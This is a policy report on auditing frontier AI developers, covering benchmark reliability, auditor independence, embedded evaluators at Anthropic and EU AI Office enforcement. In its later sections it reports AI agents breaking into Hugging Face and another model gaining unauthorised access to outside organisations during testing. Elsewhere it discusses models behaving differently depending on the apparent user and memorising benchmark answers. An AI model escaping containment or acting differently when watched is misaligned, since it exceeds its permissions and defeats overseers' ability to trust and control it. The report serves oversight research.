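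If a model's mistakes were random, 97% accuracy would give it only a 61% chance of getting all 16 answers right (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. An auditor who asks each question only once cannot tell a permanent fault from an occasional one.

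A regulator should ask for the consistent figure, here 86%, when a company claims that its system does a task reliably. The company should also state how many tries the figure covers, because a high score is harder to get with more tries. The single-try figure is still useful for estimating how many mistakes to expect across many users.

For dangerous abilities, the regulator should instead ask whether a model ever succeeds. If it gives working instructions for a weapon in one of 16 tries, the 15 failures are little reassurance. By this measure, the five best models scored 100% on the easy questions, since each could answer at least one question in every set.

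The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the maker of a text-only chatbot could fairly object to being judged by the overall score. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original versions right, and nobody tested them for consistency.

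Settings also made a large difference. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers set it to reason less before answering. An audit using the high reasoning setting would therefore be a poor guide to a product that uses the low one to save money.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Even a careful test can become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was at the time, and writes a fix, which automatic tests check. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems for unfair ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete such tasks as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomous models in the company's safety framework.

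OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on the test and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the automatic tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the full test, so even a flawless programmer might have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

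Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of them from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. The faulty tests lowered scores and the memorised answers raised them, so a score of 80% no longer showed how well a model could program.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test as well, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

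A law that named either test would soon have needed amending. Legislators would do better to specify the ability that auditors must test and let an expert body choose and replace the tests. Keeping questions secret can make a test last longer, but outsiders cannot then check those questions for faults like the missing function name. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

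### Does it matter who is asking?

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently from in ordinary use, which can distort the result. In August 2026, Transluce reported on the related question of whether models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to.

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models 280 user identities through the kind of account details a coding assistant normally sees. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the American public. For each identity, the models answered about 100 questions on each of four tasks: predicting their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimating their chances of solving hard problems, grading chatbot replies and responding to borderline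 harmful requests.

The average effect was small. When the user appeared to be one of the well-known AI figures rather than a member of the general public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. It graded 0.11 points lower out of 10 and refused borderline requests about as often. Some individuals had a larger effect. Claude's confidence in its predicted behaviour fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. When the researchers repeated part of the study with her identity on 24 models from six families, 22 became less confident, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

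Shifts of this size would not overturn most audit findings. The researchers found no effect in a pilot on a more clear-cut task, judging whether records of a model's work showed cheating. But auditors often use invented customers and companies, and the study gives them a reason to check whether a model treats real people the same way. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal a difference, because the Claude models rarely mentioned the user's identity in theirs.

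Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that experts disagree about what auditors should do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by sampling real conversations because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

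Steinhardt's objection is strongest for unreleased models, which have no ordinary users to sample. After release, though, sampling real conversations can show whether an earlier test was realistic. If a chatbot gave bad advice in 1% of test conversations and 4% of similar real ones, and the same people graded both, the auditor would know that the test had been too easy.

### Four models in seven weeks

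Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Earlier in the year, it had released four of its faster, cheaper models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026).

Other companies also release new models quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July and published their results in November. Sixteen of the 18 models in their main comparison came out between those dates. They had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they had used to help select questions, because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to its successor. A business relying on an audit of Gemini 3.5 Flash could have been using a model that the auditor had not tested.

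At its autumn pace, Google would release about 30 models a year. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes at least a few weeks and costs roughly $300,000 or more, so auditing all 30 would cost at least $9 million. Google could afford that, but qualified auditors are scarce, and many of the reports would arrive after the next model was out. The annual audits in Illinois avoid part of this problem because they check whether a company followed its own procedures, and the auditor can examine several releases together. They would still reveal little about a model released a week after the report.

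### Giving audit findings an expiry date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these conditions changed substantially, the finding would automatically lapse or carry less weight until an auditor reviewed it.

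Suppose an auditor finds that version 3 of a coding assistant resists instructions hidden in web pages, as long as its input filter is on and it cannot read email. If the company then lets it read email, the finding no longer applies, even though the model is the same. The auditor would need to test whether the assistant resists instructions hidden in emails, but might not have to repeat the rest of the audit.

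Brundage and colleagues propose checking different parts of a company at different speeds:

| What the auditor checks | When | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Management, safety culture and security | Once or twice a year | Something may change suddenly between reviews |
| Training runs, new releases and serious incidents | When they happen | The company has to report them, and someone has to decide which changes matter |
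| The system's replies, its settings and how people use it | Continuously, with software | Monitoring is expensive, raises false alarms and may involve private conversations |

Aviation regulators already require an approved organisation to apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies may update their systems far more often than these organisations change, and experts have not agreed on how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new review.

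A badly chosen trigger could miss a series of small changes. Suppose a company needs a review only if harmful replies become 25% more common from one version to the next. Ten updates that each raised the rate by 10% would never trigger a review, but together they would make harmful replies 2.6 times as common (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). If the auditor compared each version with the last one audited, the third update would trigger a review.

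Continuous monitoring could catch such changes sooner. For example, software could put the same questions to a chatbot every day and alert the auditor if the replies got worse. But if it tracked 100 measures and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, the auditor would get about one false alarm a day. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. The company might also learn the questions over time, as models did with SWE-bench Verified. In the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, full access with continuous monitoring costs several million dollars a year for each company.

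### What can wait a year

Some company practices change slowly enough to be reviewed once a year. A new model does not usually change who can delay a release, how the company protects its weights or how staff report concerns. An auditor can also learn more about a company's decisions by comparing ten releases over a year than by studying one in a hurry. Reviewing these practices every month would take scarce auditors away from testing new models.

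But practices that usually change slowly can also change suddenly. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's main contact. A yearly auditor who had examined how freely staff could talk to outsiders just before the dismissals would not have looked again for months. Dismissals like these should trigger an early review, as should a major rewrite of the company's safety framework.

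## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An early review will achieve little if the company can respond to critical findings by switching auditors. Illinois forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer there can still hire a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor has five clients that each pay $500,000 a year, and it finds a serious fault at one of them. That client must still pay for this year's report. But if the client then leaves, the auditor loses a fifth of its income, and the other four may reconsider using such a strict auditor.

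*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of this problem from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspectors favour lenient ones, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. AI companies have sometimes influenced audits more directly. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be no better than one by the company's own staff if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards.

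### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the regulator.

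The system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

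The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

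In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the repeat readings were within it. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. An auditor inventing a number would have good reason to choose one in this range, because it complies with the law without looking suspiciously low.

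Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

The researchers also had pollution measured at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

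Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They think the rules depend on one another. For example, random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements, and without repeat checks, auditors could keep a higher fee without taking the measurements. The new rules also left the rate of missing reports much the same as before, with about 30% of the plants under them failing to submit an audit each year.

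Under its old rules, Gujarat certified auditors and limited how long they could work for the same plant, but auditors still routinely filed false reports. California's planned register of AI auditors may therefore do little for their independence while companies continue to hire and pay them.

### What could carry over to AI

A regulator could assign AI auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, regardless of what they audit. A levy on developers could finance the fund. At 0.1% of revenue, it would raise at least $500,000 a year from each developer that the Illinois law covers, which is roughly what the most basic audit described by Brundage and colleagues costs.

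Repeat checks would also work for anything that auditors can count. A second team could recalculate the impact ratios in a New York hiring audit from the same records, or put the same questions to the same version of a chatbot. The chatbot results would not match exactly, because its replies are partly random. If the auditor found 10 harmful replies in 1,000 and the second team found 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the second team found 60, the regulator should ask the auditor for an explanation. The developer would have to keep the audited version available, since Gujarat's checks worked partly because they came so soon after the audits.

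Judgements are much harder to check in this way. Pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, but no instrument can measure whether a head of safety has real authority or whether a company has taken a risk seriously enough, so two honest auditors could disagree. If the regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to give the conventional answer, and an auditor who reported a new danger might earn less. A second team would be more useful for checking the evidence behind a judgement, for example whether the auditor interviewed the people named in the report and whether the documents support its conclusions.

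Random assignment also needs many competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can examine an advanced model, choosing among them at random will not make much difference, and the one chosen may lack the skills for that year's most important question.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, sold the energy company Enron both audits and consulting. According to Raji and colleagues, many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Other research suggests that financial auditors whose clients were willing to buy other services from them in future tended to produce worse audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies,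 one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Andersen's collapse shows the force of legal liability and its drawbacks. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. The collapse gave other auditors a powerful reason to be careful, but it also left large companies with four big firms to choose from instead of five.

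Investors can also sue auditors who approve false accounts. The threat of lawsuits might not work well for AI auditing, because a small non-profit could never pay for a catastrophe it failed to predict, and the risk of a ruinous lawsuit could drive it out of auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, as long as this leaves no gap in liability.

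After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit American public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Some evidence suggests that its inspections improve audits. One study in Raji and colleagues' review found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies listed in the United States. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

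The Act also requires each audit firm to periodically change the partner who leads a client's audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, spoke in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but it did not become law.

The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But a study of audit partner changes found few benefits, apart from a rise in corrections to published accounts during the new partner's first two years. New auditors may notice what their predecessors had stopped questioning, but they also need time to learn how a company works. They would probably need a lot of time at an AI developer, where the systems are complicated and change every few weeks.

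None of these reforms changed who pays. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. An oversight board can make auditors more careful, but their income still comes from the companies they audit.

### Five arrangements for AI

Proposals in 2026 range from certifying private assessors to creating a single testing body, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). CDT warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The main options differ in who chooses the auditor and who pays.

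| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the company, as in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act | The company | The company | The company has agreed to cooperate | The company can replace a strict auditor |
| Assigned by a regulator | The regulator | The company or a public fund | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The regulator may choose badly or give in to political pressure |
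| Funded from a levy | The company or the regulator | All the companies in the industry | No single company controls the fee | If companies still choose, auditors still have a reason to please them |
| Embedded in the company | So far, the company | The company, donors or the evaluator itself | The evaluator can watch decisions as staff make them | The evaluator may become too friendly with staff, and the company can end the arrangement |
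| Uninvited | The auditor | Universities, newspapers or donors | The auditor has no client to lose | The auditor has little access and may face legal threats |

Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying the auditor from a central fund. They also favour an oversight board to set rules and discipline auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports combining assignment with central funding.

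Uninvited auditors would still be useful under such a system, because they can investigate problems that neither the company nor the regulator thought to look for. They often take legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, served subpoenas on civil society groups that were scrutinising it. Legal protection for good-faith research, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend, would cost governments very little.

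### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Amodei said Anthropic would start at once, whatever its competitors did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

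The main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can test a model earlier in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, and it has since become one at OpenAI, but its point about timing is sound.

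Critics worry that evaluators who share an office with AI developers will come to think like them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators would go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A study in finance provides some evidence for this, finding that credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

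Yet Chiodo also said that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents are as useless as none. Auditors who talk to staff every day can hardly avoid getting to know them. Gradual rotation would be one compromise. If a team of six replaced two members each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience of the company.

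Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since some bank supervisors work alongside the bank's employees. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, though, and SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority held by METR, the non-profit Amodei named as an example. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with personal ties as close as some of these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

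A law could at least stop companies from ending the arrangement at will. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Friendships between evaluators and staff would remain a problem under any law.

### What Anthropic allowed METR to publish

Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but promised it would not redact a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought reserving any such right meant "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

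METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's work under stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have redacted or blocked their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment and a place to work.

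The promise was tested on 5 November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and a review of what the company had said on the subject. The review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was partly unfavourable. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

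METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, and found a difference that an auditor who had seen only the public version could not have discovered. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded it. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

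Anthropic let unfavourable findings through, but it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching its main conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a real safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

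METR reduced the problem by negotiating the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This requires a lot of trust, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

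### Dependence without payment

METR took no money from Anthropic for this work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the company in other ways.

Above all, evaluators depend on developers for access. An organisation that studies unreleased models can do little of its work if developers stop granting it access, and its staff may have joined mainly to do that work. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research admitted that this kind of concern had influenced some of their drafting at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, an evaluator cannot be fully independent if developers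 can choose whether to give it access.

Free computing is a smaller favour than money, because an evaluator cannot pay salaries with it. But an evaluator may be unable to finish an investigation without it. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, and OpenAI had earlier provided credits worth about $400,000. A public fund could buy the computing instead, even if the evaluator had to run the analysis on the company's machines to protect the company's secrets. Access is harder to replace, because only the company can provide it. Legislators could give an evaluator a fixed term of, say, two years, which the company could end early only with the regulator's consent.

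Anthropic is also working with a much larger evaluator whose commercial interests are more like Andersen's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could lose consulting work if a damning report made its clients nervous. Nothing suggests that this has affected its judgement, but rules for financial auditors exist because such effects are hard to prove in individual cases. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

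### Too few auditors, and nobody to check them

Independence rules are hard to enforce when few people can do the audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because only an expert in that role can judge the work. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks. Placing six embedded evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would require 36 people with rare skills, many of whom could earn more by joining a developer. METR already has staff working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

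When auditors are scarce, a company that dismisses one may struggle to find another, which can protect the auditor. But scarcity also protects bad auditors. A regulator with only three qualified organisations to choose from would hesitate to ban one, because that would reduce choice, as the loss of Andersen did for large companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would prevent someone from auditing former colleagues a month after leaving, or from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. They would also shrink the supply of auditors, since many people who understand the newest models have recently worked for a developer. Suppose 60 of 100 qualified people had done so within the past two years. A two-year ban on all auditing would leave 40. Banning those 60 only from auditing their former employers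 would keep all 100 available for some audits and still prevent the most direct conflicts.

To increase the supply of auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting them at several levels and in several specialities, and letting smaller organisations combine their expertise in a single audit. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and contracts to include standard terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would supervise auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation.

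Such a body would need its own experts and would have to recruit them from the same small group. It could start small and, like Gujarat's engineering colleges, choose a fifth of audits at random and repeat a few of the tests in each without warning the auditor.

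## What can a regulator do with an audit, and what else does it need?

A second team may confirm that an audit was accurate, but the fault remains until someone gets the company to fix it. Kun describes accountability as a chain in which each step leads to the next only with some probability. Bovens's definition includes explanation, judgement and consequences, and Kun adds a last step, in which the company changes its AI system. The regulator also needs a way to punish a company that refuses to answer, or it may never get an explanation.

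### From an adverse finding to a penalty

Suppose an auditor in Illinois finds that a developer released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. The early release could well be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The attorney general's staff must notice the finding in their redacted copy of the report, judge how serious it is and decide whether to sue.

If the auditor also noticed that the model gives dangerous advice to people with diabetes, the attorney general would need another law to act on the finding, because this one covers only catastrophic risks.

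| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The regulator gets the whole finding | The company redacts the important part |
| Checking | Competent staff read the report and test its evidence | Staff overlook faults, as New York City's did |
| Judgement | A legal standard makes the finding a violation | The law sets no pass mark or does not cover the harm |
| Sanction | The regulator can impose a serious penalty and is willing to | The penalty costs less than obeying the law |
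| Correction | The company fixes the fault and someone checks the repair | The company pays and changes little, or its next model has the same fault |

The size of the penalty can matter as much as the quality of the audit. If a developer has annual revenue of $1.2 billion and a new model will add a tenth of that each year, every month of delay costs about $10 million. The developer would lose less by breaking a promise to finish the tests before release, even if it paid the maximum penalty for a first violation. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study of New York's hiring audits, warns that companies may treat weak penalties as a cost of doing business.

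### Which audits have led to change?

Some audits have changed companies' behaviour without any legal penalty. To find out what made the difference, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022. They read through the proceedings of smaller conferences and searched two large digital libraries for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They also examined selected examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms, consultancies and company-commissioned reports. They counted many kinds of effect, including news coverage of a previously overlooked harm.

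Only some of the audits led to the changes their authors wanted. Academics usually aimed to publish a paper and rarely demanded anything specific from the company. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability.

Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a technology news site, contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its advertising tools for housing ads. Other successes came from groups that could go to court. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped end the use of algorithms that graded school-leavers and sorted visa applications. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to disability support in Idaho.

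Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect depended more on its goals, its target and how the auditor communicated the results than on its timing or whether the company had hired the auditor. Effective auditors tended to name a particular company or agency and demand a particular change, and they often worked with the people the system had harmed. By contrast, HireVue commissioned its own audit, set the scope and faced no specific demands from the auditor. It announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

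These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not give success rates, because the researchers picked prominent organisations outside academia, whose successes are easier to find than their failures. A random sample of newspaper investigations would probably look less impressive. The effects of academic audits can also take years to appear, as "Gender Shades" showed. Public pressure may work less well for the most dangerous abilities of AI models, because an auditor who finds a new route to a biological weapon cannot responsibly publish it. A regulator has to supply the pressure in such a case.

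### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

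The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission therefore has the power Kun considers necessary for getting answers.

The AI Office prefers to start with persuasion. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its legal powers if these are not enough. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This could fix a fault much faster than years of litigation would, if someone checks that the developer does what it promised.

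The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It then turned to two incidents from that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

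According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission asked for, among other things, every instance in which a model had breached containment. It also asked whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the Hugging Face break-in was part of a wider pattern, but a regulator can ask about that without a company's permission.

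On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether either company broke the law. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents began in tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If the lawyers are right, the chain will break at the judgement step. The Commission might know exactly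 what happened and be able to impose a huge fine, but have no violation to punish.

### Inspection by the regulator

The Commission's requests resemble regulatory inspection, the term the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* uses for checking whether an algorithmic system complies with regulations or norms. An inspector can follow a lead into areas an auditor's contract does not cover. The AI Now Institute adds that successful inspections have had narrow aims. Australia's competition authority, for instance, wanted to know whether Trivago had broken a clear legal standard. In such cases, regulators also examine evidence outside the algorithm, such as executives' testimony.

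But many regulators lack the legal powers or skills for this work, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Groves found that even those that can inspect algorithms, including the Australian authority and the Netherlands Court of Audit, have rarely done so. Regulators also need a reason to inspect one company rather than another, and an audit can provide one.

### The incident California did not have to hear about

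A report of an accident can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents are not known to have injured anyone, and they were taking a test when they escaped. OpenAI did disclose the break-in publicly, and it notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv.

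Exempting evaluations from incident reporting is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, and officials would struggle to find the real emergencies among thousands of expected failures. But the exemption makes little sense once an agent has broken into another organisation's computers. California could limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The state would also have to add serious unauthorised access to the list of reportable incidents, because a break-in that hurts nobody might otherwise not qualify.

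This gap undermines the design of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as trusting companies to choose their own safety practices while helping the government verify their claims. Officials can hardly verify a claim that a model is under control if they do not hear when it escapes. The paper says California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

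Even a well-drafted reporting rule depends on the company noticing an incident and admitting it. The AI Office has therefore opened confidential channels for whistleblowers, for people with complaints and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A hospital that notices its chatbot getting worse after an update could report it through the channel for businesses, months before the next yearly audit.

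### Lawsuits and approval before release

A lawsuit starts with a particular injury, which an auditor may never hear about. A court can also compel evidence of what the company knew. The threat of paying damages gives a company a reason to look for faults that no regulation covers.

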